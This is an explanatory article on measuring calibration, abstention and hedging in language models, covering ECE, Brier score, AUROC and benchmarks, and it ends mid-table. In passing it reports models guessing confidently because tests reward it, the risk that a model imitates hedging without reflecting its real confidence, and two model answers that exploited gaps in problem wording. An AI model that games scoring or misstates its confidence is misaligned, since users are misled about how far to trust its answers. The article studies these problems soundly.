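# Measuring honest uncertainty in language model answers, and whether the measures can be combined

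## What honest uncertainty means and how an answer shows it

A language model is a computer program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, picking each token according to probabilities it learned from a very large amount of text. Many people use language models to look up facts, and some of the answers are false. Researchers call a plausible but false statement from a model a hallucination. A false answer does less damage if it comes with a warning to check it. Honest uncertainty means giving that warning when there is doubt and leaving it out when there is none.

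One obscure question is what Adam Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI, titled his doctoral dissertation. The answer is *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning*. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots this question in May 2025 and got three wrong titles. Of the four possible replies below, the first uses the wrong title ChatGPT gave, and the other three are illustrations.

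1. A confident error: "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning."
2. A hedged error: "I'm not sure, but it may have been *Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning*."
3. An abstention: "I don't know the title."
4. A correct answer buried in hedges: "I could easily be wrong, and my information may be incomplete, so do check this, but it might possibly be *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning*."

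The confident error would harm someone compiling a bibliography most, because nothing in it prompts them to check. After the abstention, they have to search for the title themselves. After the hedged error, they have to do the same search, but they start with a false lead. The buried answer is correct, but its wording is so close to that of the hedged error that they have to look it up anyway. Its hedges misrepresent the model's state if the model produces the right title every time someone asks, but they are fair, though long-winded, if it produces that title one time in five.

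Researchers measure three parts of honest uncertainty, and the four replies touch all of them.

A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy. Confidence here means the probability of being correct that a model states, implies by its wording, or shows in its internal probabilities. Of the answers a model gives with 80% confidence, about 80% should be right. A confident error counts against a model's calibration, but measuring calibration takes many answers, because one answer can't show how often the model is right at a given level of confidence.

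Recognition of knowledge gaps is a model's ability to abstain (decline to answer) on questions it would get wrong while still answering those it would get right. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) point out in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that a model can reach zero hallucinations by refusing every question it is unsure of, but would then be practically useless. Testers therefore also track coverage, the share of questions a model answers.

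The remaining part is hedging that suits the context. A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a claim, such as "probably". It should match the model's doubt, which researchers call faithful uncertainty, and it should also help the reader. Kalai and colleagues give an example of a hedge that fits the doubt but sounds absurd: "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th." The reason for the doubt matters too. Yona and colleagues contrast a model that is unsure what the user meant with one that does not recall the fact. The user should rephrase the question in the first case and look up the fact in the second, but can't tell which case applies from a bare "maybe".

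Yona and colleagues argue that hedging serves a different purpose from abstaining. Suppose a model has 60% confidence in each of 100 answers and is well calibrated. If it abstains on all of them, it avoids 40 errors but withholds 60 correct answers. If it hedges suitably instead, the user gets the 60 correct answers and a warning about the 40 wrong ones. They also propose that "hallucination" should mean only a confident error. The hedged error about the dissertation is not a hallucination under that definition, but it is under the more common one, which Kalai and colleagues use. A developer could lower its hallucination figures just by switching definitions, so published figures can be compared safely only where they are based on the same definition.

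### The signals a tester can read

Nobody can observe a model's doubt directly. Testers infer it from five signals.

| Signal | What the tester reads | What it requires | Closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | How likely the model was to write each token of its answer | Access to numbers behind the text | Often missing or restricted |
| Agreement between samples | How often the model gives the same answer when asked again | Many calls per question, and a way to match answers by meaning | Available, at a price |
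| Stated percentage | A number such as "80% sure" | A request for the number | Available |
| Hedging words | "Probably", "I may be wrong" | A person or a second model to turn words into a degree of confidence | Available |
| Abstention | "I don't know" | A rule for recognising such replies | Available |

A closed model is one whose developer offers it only as a service and keeps its parameters private. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, distinguishes black-box access (the text alone), gray-box access (the text and some internal signals) and white-box access (everything, including the parameters). According to *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), another survey, methods that use internal signals give more precise estimates but are less useful when a developer hides those signals.

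OpenAI and Anthropic both limit what a tester can measure, according to their own documents. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* says that the model returns token probabilities only when the user sets its reasoning effort to "none", so that it replies without first working through the problem at length. Requests for them at any other setting produce an error. A tester can therefore read the token probabilities of GPT-5.4 only with its reasoning off, and with its reasoning on the model may give different answers and be uncertain about different things. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes a more restrictive interface, which runs software written for OpenAI's models on Claude. This interface ignores requests for token probabilities and always leaves that field of the reply empty. It also returns one answer per request, so twenty samples take twenty requests. For recent Claude models it rejects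 requests to lower the temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters into the choice of each token, so a tester can sample repeatedly only at the default level of randomness.

Each of the five signals can mislead. Token probabilities, for example, apply to a particular wording, and a fact can be worded in several ways. A model that is certain where Kalai studied may split its probability between "Carnegie Mellon" and "CMU", so each answer looks uncertain.

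Agreement between samples avoids this problem if the tester groups answers by meaning. OpenAI's *why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the research by Kalai and colleagues, reports that one widely used chatbot gave three different titles for the dissertation, all confident and all wrong. Someone who asked only once would have seen no sign of error. But samples can also agree on a falsehood. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 every time. The right number is 1, so at least half of the samples gave the same wrong answer.

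A stated percentage is easy to get, but it is more text from the same model and may not match the other signals. Hedging words are vague, and they may apply to only part of a reply. *MetaFaith* (2025) gives the example of a sentence that calls Obama an American politician without hedging, then adds that he was "possibly born in 1961". A tester who assigns one level of confidence to the whole sentence misses that difference. Abstention is easy to spot, but it does not show degrees of confidence, and a model may also decline because its developer has ruled the subject out, whether or not it could answer correctly.

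*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested 24 methods that need only a model's text, on four models and four dataset settings, and found that none was best in every case. Methods that combine several signals of uncertainty did well under most conditions. This complicates comparisons of published scores, because two careful testers can read different signals from the same model and reach different conclusions about it.

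### Accuracy, calibration and honesty

People often confuse three properties of a good answer. Accuracy means that the answer is right. Calibration means that confidence matches how often answers are right. Honesty, in the narrow sense used here, means that the wording matches the model's internal estimate of what is true.

Yona and colleagues define "what the model itself holds" by behaviour. A model is uncertain about an answer to the extent that it is likely to give a conflicting answer if asked again. This definition does not require a program to have beliefs as a person does. Under it, "I am confident" is honest exactly when the model would repeat its answer. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) also separates honesty from accuracy, but it studies models under pressure to lie.

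Three imaginary models show how the properties come apart. Each has one of them and lacks the other two.

| The model has only | Answers that are right | Confidence in its words | Confidence in repeated samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 60% | 95% |
| Calibration | 60% | 60% on every answer | 95% on half the questions, 25% on the rest |
| Honesty | 20% | 95% | 95% |

The accurate model is nearly always right and nearly always gives the same answer when asked again, yet its answers state only 60% confidence. That figure is too low to match either its accuracy or its internal confidence. The model routinely understates its confidence, as the buried answer about the dissertation did.

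The calibrated model says "60% sure" with every answer, and 60% of its answers are right, so its calibration is perfect. But some of its answers are firm and others are near-guesses, and it describes both in the same words. Yona and colleagues use nearly the same example, a fixed confidence of 0.6, to show that calibration does not guarantee discrimination, which is how well confidence separates a model's right answers from its wrong ones. Here the stated confidence does not separate them at all, so a user cannot use it to tell which answers are more likely to be right.

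The honest model is usually wrong, but it would give the same false answer if asked again, and its confident wording accurately reflects that consistency. Yona and colleagues call such cases "honest mistakes" and hold that only more knowledge can fix them. Better hedging would not help, because the model has no uncertainty to express.

Testers also need different information to check each property. They can check accuracy with one answer and the truth, but calibration requires many answers and the truth about all of them. Checking honesty requires no answer key, but it does require some way to read the model's own state. Yona and colleagues see this as a reason for optimism, because a model does not have to know whether its answer is true to report how firmly it holds it. The main difficulty they name is that a model might learn to imitate the style of honest doubt without drawing on its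 own state, for instance by hedging whenever a question mentions something rare. An ordinary test might not distinguish this imitation from honest doubt.

Current models fall well short of honest uncertainty. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) reports that even strong models can give divergent answers when asked the same question repeatedly, while their wording typically has either no hedges or hedges that do not reflect the divergence.

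### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Part of the explanation may lie in how developers test their models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. Suppose a model has a probability *p* of being right. Its expected score from answering is

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*,

and its expected score from abstaining is 0. Answering is better whenever *p* is above zero, however slightly. Kalai and colleagues state this as a general result: whatever a test-taker believes about the correct answer, abstaining is never the best response under such grading.

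If a test asks for 1,000 people's birthdays and gives one point per correct answer, a model that has no information about them and picks dates at random has about one chance in 365 of being right each time. On average, it would score nearly three points and make about 997 false statements. A model that answers "I don't know" every time would make no false statements but score zero, so it would rank below the model that guesses.

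Grading only for correct answers also rewards guessing by models that know a good deal. Kalai and colleagues imagine a Model A that signals its uncertainty correctly and never hallucinates, and a similar Model B that always guesses when unsure. If both know the answers to 60 questions out of 100, and B guesses 4 of the other 40 correctly, B scores 64 and A scores 60, although B has made 36 false statements and A none. Hedging does not help A either. If the grader checks only whether the title of the dissertation is right, the confident error, the hedged error and the abstention all score zero, and only the buried answer earns a point. Giving a model access to a search engine does not remove the incentive, because a guess can still gain points whenever the search fails to settle the question.

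Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine graded answers strictly as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades replies on a ten-point scale, but they suspect that "I don't know" may still score lower than a passable reply containing a hallucination.

The arithmetic is correct, but it shows only which behaviour earns the most points. It does not prove that models guess because developers tune them to such tests, though that is plausible, since developers compete on these scores.

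### Combining the measures

A fairer test would have to give an abstention more credit than a wrong answer, and someone would have to decide how much more. Even then, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, sorting replies into right, wrong and "I don't know" leaves out degrees of doubt, which are most of what hedging conveys. Calibration, abstention and hedging each have their own measures, which can rank the same models differently. It is not yet known whether one score can represent all three and, if so, how to calculate it.

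There are four main views on how to score honest uncertainty. Some would decide how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, and derive the scoring formula from that. Kalai and colleagues argue, in their preprint and in a paper in *Nature*, that the test should state this penalty in the question, so that the model can work out when answering is worth the risk. Others would put the separate measures on a common scale and add them up, weighting each by how much it matters. A fourth group would report the measures side by side as a profile.

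## Measuring whether stated confidence matches accuracy

Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions and attach a percentage confidence to each answer. Model P assigns 60% to every answer and gets 60 right. Model Q assigns 90% to 50 answers, of which 40 are right, and 40% to the other 50, of which 20 are right, so it also gets 60 right in total. P's percentages match its accuracy exactly and Q's are slightly off, but Q's are more useful because a user can see from them which half of the answers most needs checking. The usual measures of numerical confidence differ on which of these two models ranks higher.

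### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. The tester sorts the answers into groups, called bins, by their confidence (0–10%, 10–20% and so on) and plots one point per bin, with the average confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of right answers on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated model's points all lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence. P has a single point, on the diagonal at 60%. Q has one point on the diagonal at 40%, and one below it, at 90% confidence and 80% accuracy.

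Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average vertical distance between the points and the diagonal, with each bin weighted by the number of answers in it:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

Here *N* is the number of answers, *n*ᵦ is the number in bin *b*, and the sum runs over all bins. The best possible ECE is 0. P's ECE is 0, and Q's is 0.5 × |0.80 − 0.90| + 0.5 × |0.40 − 0.40| = 0.05.

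The ECE depends on the width of the bins. Suppose a model answers 50 questions with 90% confidence and gets 35 right, then answers another 50 with 70% confidence and gets 45 right. With bins ten points wide, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 20 points in both bins, so the ECE is 0.20. With one bin from 50% to 100%, average confidence and accuracy are both 80%, so the ECE is 0, even though the model is less accurate when its confidence is higher. Very narrow bins can instead make the ECE too high. If a bin holds one answer, its accuracy can only be 0% or 100%, so even a reasonable confidence of 60% produces a gap of 40 or 60 points.

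Researchers use different sets of bins. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, used five bins, covering only confidence from 50% up. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, used ten equal bins plus an eleventh for answers given with exactly 100% confidence. Because ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, they also reported overconfidence separately, as average confidence minus accuracy.

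Some tests use a variant of ECE called root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error. It squares each bin's gap before averaging and then takes the square root, so large gaps count for more. Q's RMS error is √(0.5 × 0.10²), or about 0.07, while its ECE is 0.05, so an RMS figure from one test isn't comparable with an ECE from another.

### The Brier score

The Brier score needs no bins. Glenn Brier proposed it in 1950 for judging weather forecasts, and it is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome:

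Brier = (1/*N*) × Σ (*pᵢ* − *yᵢ*)²

where *pᵢ* is the confidence in answer *i*, and *yᵢ* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25 whatever happens. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a model gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it really holds.

Each of P's right answers adds (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 and each wrong one adds 0.6² = 0.36, so its score is (60 × 0.16 + 40 × 0.36) / 100 = 0.24. Q's score is (40 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.81 + 20 × 0.36 + 30 × 0.16) / 100 = 0.205, which is lower, so Q is the better model by this measure.

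The reason becomes clear when the score is split into three parts, as A. H. Murphy did in 1973:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy at each level of confidence. Lower is better, despite the name, because it measures error. Resolution is the average squared gap between the accuracy at each level and the overall accuracy. It is large when a model's high-confidence answers are right more often than its low-confidence ones. Uncertainty is the overall accuracy multiplied by the overall error rate, so it does not depend on the model's stated confidence.

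Q's reliability term is 0.5 × (0.90 − 0.80)² + 0 = 0.005. Its resolution is 0.5 × (0.80 − 0.60)² + 0.5 × (0.40 − 0.60)² = 0.04, and its uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Its Brier score is therefore 0.005 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.205. P has the same uncertainty term but zero for the other two, so its score is 0.24. Q's imperfect calibration worsens its score by 0.005, but separating its more accurate answers from its less accurate ones improves the score by eight times as much.

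The uncertainty term makes Brier scores hard to compare between models that differ in accuracy. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) ranks 15 models by Brier score and describes the lowest scorer, Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.103, as the best calibrated, ahead of the most accurate, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. A human tester scored 0.105 while getting 70.5% of the questions right. The tester would have scored 0.208 by stating 70.5% confidence every time, so judging each question separately roughly halved their score. Gemini got 82.7% right and could have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% confidence every time. Five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing randomly among four options and always stating 25% confidence.

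### AUROC

AUROC measures discrimination alone. The letters stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", but there is a simpler way to read it. Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random. AUROC is the probability that the right one has the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half:

AUROC = (pairs in which the right answer has higher confidence + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

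A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Below 0.5, wrong answers tend to get the higher confidence.

All of P's pairs are ties, so its AUROC is 0.5. Q has 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones, which form 2,400 pairs. In 40 × 30 = 1,200 of them, the right answer has 90% confidence and the wrong one has 40%. Another 40 × 10 + 20 × 30 = 1,000 are ties, and in the remaining 200 the wrong answer has the higher confidence. Q's AUROC is therefore (1,200 + 500) / 2,400, or about 0.71.

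| Measure | What it rewards | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE (lower is better) | Confidence that matches accuracy on average | 0 | 0.05 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | Accuracy, calibration and discrimination together | 0.24 | 0.205 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | Higher confidence on right answers than on wrong ones | 0.5 | 0.71 |

The model with the perfect ECE is the less informative one. A developer who knows a model's accuracy on some test could get a perfect ECE just by making the model state that figure as its confidence in every answer. Kalai and colleagues note that a model that always states 0% confidence has no calibration error if all its answers are wrong, and the largest possible error if they are all right. AUROC, by contrast, doesn't measure calibration. If Q stated 9% and 4% instead of 90% and 40%, its AUROC would stay at 0.71 while its ECE rose to more than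 0.5.

### How testers get a number from a model

All these measures need a number for each answer, and testers have three main ways to get one.

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for it. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) told models to give an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. For multiple-choice questions, Michael and colleagues asked for a probability for every option, and if the probabilities did not add up to 1, they divided each by the total. If a model gives three options 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, its confidence in the first is therefore counted as 67%, not 80%. Stated percentages can be coarse. On one of their tests, four of the six chat models gave only round figures, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gave them just 18% of the time.

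Testers can also show the model a question with a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and read the probability of the token "yes" or "true". Differences in wording matter less here, because "Carnegie Mellon" and "CMU" can both get a probability near 100%. If token probabilities are unavailable, testers can ask the model to state the probability in words. Michael and colleagues did this with 2,000 ready-made answers, half of them deliberately false, and found the models overconfident.

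Testers can also estimate confidence from agreement between samples. If seven of ten replies give the same answer, the confidence in it is 70%. In *Annotation-Efficient Honesty Alignment via Confidence Elicitation and Calibration*, Ni, Bi and colleagues reduce the need for repeated calls. They first train a model to predict its own rate of agreement, which needs no answer key, and then adjust the predictions using answers marked right or wrong. About 1,000 marked answers, 0.18% of those available, brought the model close to their best result.

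Calibration results depend on both the prompt and how confidence is measured. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of questions about little-known facts. When the prompt only asked for a confidence with each answer, the model's ECE was 0.172. Adding principles about truthfulness and a scoring scheme for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions lowered the ECE to 0.104 and the Brier score from 0.218 to 0.186, without retraining. On a small Llama model, token probabilities were better calibrated than stated percentages, but the companies behind the other two models in the comparison did not make token probabilities available.

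How well a model predicts its own success depends partly on what it is asked to rate. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) compared twelve models' predictions when they rated their confidence, their ability or the effort a task would take. On standard tasks, OpenAI's GPT model overestimated its success by 10.8 percentage points when rating its confidence but by only 0.4 when rating its ability. Claude did best when rating its confidence, which was 2.5 points too low on average, while its effort ratings were 16.9 points too low. No single wording therefore suits every model. Because overestimates and underestimates can cancel out in these averages, a gap near zero does not prove good calibration on individual tasks.

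A published calibration error therefore describes a model together with a prompt and a way of reading confidence.

### Overconfidence and difficulty

Khaitan and colleagues summarise the earlier research in two findings. Kadavath and colleagues and Lin and colleagues, both in 2022, found that language models have information about what they do and do not know. Later work, including a 2024 study by Xiong and colleagues, found that the confidence models state tends to be much higher than their accuracy. Newer studies support both findings, but also show that whether models are overconfident or underconfident, and by how much, depends on the questions.

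Michael and colleagues preregistered their analysis and tested 11 models from 2025 and earlier on six sets of questions. The models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic problems from a law school admission test, where average accuracy was 58.6%. All but the smallest model were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, which were easy for the models.

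The sets differ in subject as well as difficulty, so the researchers built another, LifeEval, in which only the difficulty changes. Each prompt gives a person's sex and minimum age, and the model outputs a guess at the age at death and a probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US government life tables give the real probability for each guess, so the researchers can check each stated probability directly instead of estimating accuracy from hundreds of answers. On the hardest version, within one year, the models' stated probability averaged 34.2%, while the real figure was 9.6%. They tended to be underconfident on easier versions. The average ECE was 0.037 for models trained to reason before answering and 0.150 for ordinary chat models.

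Psychologists described the same "hard-easy effect" in people in the 1970s. One explanation, which doesn't require people to overrate their own ability, is that confidence is only a noisy guide to accuracy, so it falls too little when questions get harder and rises too little when they get easier. If so, a single calibration error depends almost as much on the difficulty of the test as on the model.

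### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, is the best-known hard test that reports calibration. When Phan and colleagues released it in January 2025, no model got more than 13.4% right, and RMS calibration errors ranged from 73% to 89%. In an August 2025 version of Scale AI's leaderboard, *Humanity's Last Exam*, the most accurate model got 25.3% right, with a calibration error of 50%. In the current version, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, the most accurate model gets 54.8% right, with an error of 39%.

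The last column below is 100 minus accuracy, which is the error a model would have if its stated confidence were 100% for every answer.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | RMS calibration error (%) | Error if always certain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, at the test's release | 2.7 | 89 | 97 |
| Leader in August 2025 | 25.3 | 50 | 75 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2 | 47 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3 | 38 | 56 |
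| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4 | 51 | 54 |
| Second on the current leaderboard | 46.5 | 20 | 54 |
| Leader on the current leaderboard | 54.8 | 39 | 45 |

Calibration errors have fallen a great deal since the release, partly because accuracy has risen. A model that always says it is 100% confident will have a lower calibration error if it gets more answers right. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's calibration error is only about three points lower than such a model's. The model just above it in the ranking has almost the same accuracy and a calibration error of 20%, so good accuracy on this test does not determine whether a model is well calibrated.

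The way Phan and colleagues chose the questions also inflates the errors. They tried each candidate question on several leading models and kept it only if the models failed, or did no better than chance on multiple choice. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempts reached human reviewers. If a perfectly calibrated model gave 1,000 answers with 90% confidence and got 100 wrong, then on a test made of those 100 questions it would have 90% confidence and no right answers. The effect should be weaker for later models, which were not used in the selection, but they may well make some of the same mistakes.

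Faulty answer keys add to the problem, because a confident right answer looks like overconfidence when the key marks it wrong. *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected questions in the exam and retested Gemini 3 Pro. The model's accuracy rose from 40.4% to 48.2%, and its calibration error fell from 56% to 49%. On the corrected questions alone, the calibration error fell from 74% to 45%.

### Bad probabilities that still rank well

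Khaitan and colleagues used open problems, which have no answer key. In August 2026 they asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it estimated it had at least an even chance of settling. The model gave a probability for each and then spent up to three weeks working on them. The researchers removed problems that others had already solved and some with faulty wording, which left 87.

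The model's average stated probability was 61.7%, but it settled only nine of the 87, or 10.3%. Settling nine is a remarkable mathematical result, but the forecasts were very poor, since the stated probabilities implied about 54 successes. The ECE was 0.513, almost exactly the difference between the two averages, because the model was overconfident in every bin. The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by stating 50% each time or the roughly 0.09 from stating 10%.

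Yet the AUROC was 0.714, almost the same as Q's. The model solved four of the 17 problems to which it gave at least 75% (23.5%), and five of the other 70 (7.1%). A mathematician with limited time could sensibly start with the problems given the highest percentages, as long as they didn't treat those percentages as the real chances of success.

The AUROC rests on only nine successes, though, so a few answers can change it. Two of the model's answers exploited conditions missing from the researchers' versions of the problems. Before the researchers removed the faulty questions, counting those two answers as successes gave an AUROC of 0.660, and counting them as failures gave 0.718. The model also chose the problems itself and left out any it rated below 50%, so the study doesn't test how good its low probabilities are.

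*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) includes an analysis of overconfidence in wrong answers alone. Of 167 wrong answers from six laboratories' models, 120 (72%) had a stated confidence above 80%, and only 15 had one below 50%. These figures are useful to anyone who plans to treat low confidence as a warning sign, but they don't measure calibration. A model that assigns 95% confidence to each of 1,000 answers and gets 950 right is perfectly calibrated, even though it was highly confident in all 50 wrong answers. The paper supports its claim of overconfidence with a separate comparison, in which models that reported 90–100% confidence were right far less often than that.

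### How training moves confidence

Developers usually train a model to predict text first, then train it further to improve its performance on tasks such as reasoning. These later stages are called post-training. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of post-training on one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using the same pool of mathematics problems for each. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate correct worked solutions by a larger model. In reinforcement learning, it tried the problems itself and got a reward when the final answer was right. In on-policy distillation, it wrote its own solutions and the larger model supplied corrections token by token.

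Li and colleagues compute a confidence score from token probabilities. The score is higher when the model's next-token probabilities are concentrated on fewer options. It is not a probability of being right, so ECE does not apply to it. They measure discrimination, though they call it calibration.

They measured the model's confidence before, during and after its reasoning. For confidence before reasoning, they used AUROC to check whether it was higher on problems the model later solved. For confidence after reasoning, they sampled many solutions to each problem and compared a majority vote among all the solutions with a vote among only the 10% with the highest confidence. If confidence carries useful information, the second vote should be correct more often. The figures below are averages over four mathematics tests.

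| Version of the model | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, vote among all (%) | Accuracy, vote among most confident 10% (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.594 | 46.2 | 46.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.526 | 59.8 | 54.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4 | 62.8 |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5 | 53.5 |

The model trained with reinforcement learning had the worst confidence signal before reasoning and the best one after it. Its AUROC before reasoning was 0.320, which means it tended to be more confident on the problems it would fail. Once it had chosen an approach, its confidence better distinguished right solutions from wrong ones, and selecting by confidence raised its score by 5.4 points. The distilled model's confidence was useful early, but late in a solution it became higher for wrong attempts than for right ones, and selecting by confidence lowered its score by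 5 points.

Supervised fine-tuning gave the most useful signal during reasoning. On problems from AIME 2024, a competition for school students, the researchers cut off solutions when their confidence dropped too low and excluded them from the count. Accuracy rose from 18.8% to 26.9%, with only 30% of the original text retained.

These results come from one 7-billion-parameter model working on mathematics, which is much smaller than the largest current systems, and they don't measure how training changes the percentages a model states in words. They do show that a developer can raise a model's accuracy by more than ten points while making its confidence a worse guide to accuracy at one stage of training and a better one at another. A tester who measures only once could miss either change.

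### Answers without a key or a number

All the measures so far depend on knowing whether an answer is right. Khaitan and colleagues needed specialists in geometric analysis and computer-checked proofs to find out, and they still had to drop 13 of their 100 problems. The measures also require an answer to mark. If a model abstains, the tester must either leave the question out or require a guess, and the choice affects the score. Zong and colleagues required guesses. With their full prompt, GPT-5 mini's ECE was 0.104 over all questions but 0.147 over those on which it did not abstain.

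Ordinary conversation is even further from these tests. Someone who asks whether to repair an old boiler or replace it may get a price estimate, two facts about efficiency, a guess about how long the boiler will last and a recommendation. Some of those can be right or wrong, but the recommendation has no answer key, and the reply probably doesn't include a percentage. A tester could ask for one afterwards, but it would be hard to say which claims it applied to, and the user would never have seen it. The user can judge the reply's confidence only from its wording, perhaps a "probably" or an "it depends".

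## Measuring whether a model declines when it does not know

Tests of abstention score a model's refusals, which calibration measures cannot do because they need an answer to score. A refusal counts in the model's favour if the model had no sound basis for an answer, and against it if the model could have answered correctly. Refusing can be the right response to a question for three main reasons.

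| Gap | Example | Suitable reply | Which models should decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the fact | The dimensions of *Surface 6*, an artwork by Abir Karmakar | "I don't know" | Those that don't know it |
| Nobody has the answer | What Julius Caesar dreamed about on his tenth birthday | "No record of that exists" | All |
| The question is faulty | The height of Mount Everbriar, which does not exist, or the dose for a dog on 5 mg/kg of prednisone whose owner hasn't given its weight | A correction, or a request for the missing detail | All |

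The artwork and mountain examples come from *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), and the dog example comes from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025).

To test whether a model declines when it doesn't know a fact, a tester writes questions with known answers and compares the replies with the answer key. The tester can't label a question in advance as one the model should decline, because a model that knows the answer, such as the dimensions of an artwork, should give it. When a model declines, the tester can only find out whether it would have been right by asking again and insisting on a guess.

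Testers can label questions in advance as ones nobody can answer, but these labels can go out of date, as they did for some of Khaitan and colleagues' conjectures. An answerable question can also become unanswerable. Kirichenko and colleagues count a question about current events as unanswerable if the right answer has changed since the models' training data ended.

Faulty questions are the easiest to make in bulk. Kirichenko and colleagues copied mathematics and science problems from well-known tests and deleted everything before the final question. A resulting question might be "How much does she earn in a week?", without her wage or hours. They kept the original problems in the test as a control.

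A model can handle one of these gaps and fail on another. Fan and colleagues wrote 350 short questions, some about obscure but real artworks and research papers and some about invented ones, using the same templates for both. The models often declined the questions about invented items but tended to guess at those about real ones. The researchers suggest that models guess because an obscure real title leaves a faint trace in the training data, whereas an invented one leaves none. If so, a test that uses only invented people and places will make models look more cautious than they are with real but little-known facts, which users are more likely to ask about.

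### Why the test needs answerable questions

Suppose a test has 100 unanswerable questions, which a model should decline, and 100 ordinary ones that the models can answer. Model R declines all 200. Model S declines 70 of the unanswerable questions and 5 of the ordinary ones. A tester who looked only at the unanswerable questions would rank R first, although R is useless because it never answers anything.

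Two standard measures separate the models:

recall = suitable abstentions / all questions that call for abstention

precision = suitable abstentions / all abstentions

R has a recall of 100% but a precision of 50%. S has a recall of 70% and a precision of 70/75, or 93%. Precision can't be calculated without the ordinary questions, because every refusal on the other half of the questions is suitable by definition.

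Tests of missing facts have no unanswerable half, so they need a different safeguard against a model that reaches a hallucination rate of zero by declining every question. They must also report how many questions the model got right.

### AA-Omniscience

The testing firm Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025 to measure both what models know and whether they guess when they don't know. The launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), justifies penalising guesses about facts in particular on the grounds that an invented fact is never useful, while a failed attempt at new software may be.

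An automated system that uses OpenAI's GPT-5 writes the questions in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). It draws facts from authoritative publications and turns them into questions with one short answer. The questions cover 42 topics in six fields: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. The system also revises its drafts. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the system narrowed the question to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It discards questions it can't repair, such as one about how much copper the Bingham Canyon mine would produce at a price of 70 cents a pound.

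The firm tries the questions on models from several laboratories to make sure the questions are hard enough, so the results are a poor guide to how often a model makes things up in response to everyday questions. Jackson and colleagues also acknowledge that using GPT-5 to write the questions could favour models of the same family.

Models answer without a search engine. The prompt asks for just the answer and adds that admitting ignorance is better than getting it wrong. Another model then grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of replies with each grade, in that order, the three measures are:

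accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

The net score, which the firm first called the Omniscience Index, runs from −100 to 100. The hallucination rate is the share of a model's failures in which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining or giving a nearly correct one. Because the denominator excludes correct replies, the rate is not the share of all the model's answers that are false.

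The first models ranked very differently on the three measures. In the table below, the share of wrong answers and the net score can be calculated from the other two columns, and the last row shows the results of declining every question.

| Model, November 2025 | Accuracy (%) | Hallucination rate (%) | Wrong answers (% of all questions) | Net score |
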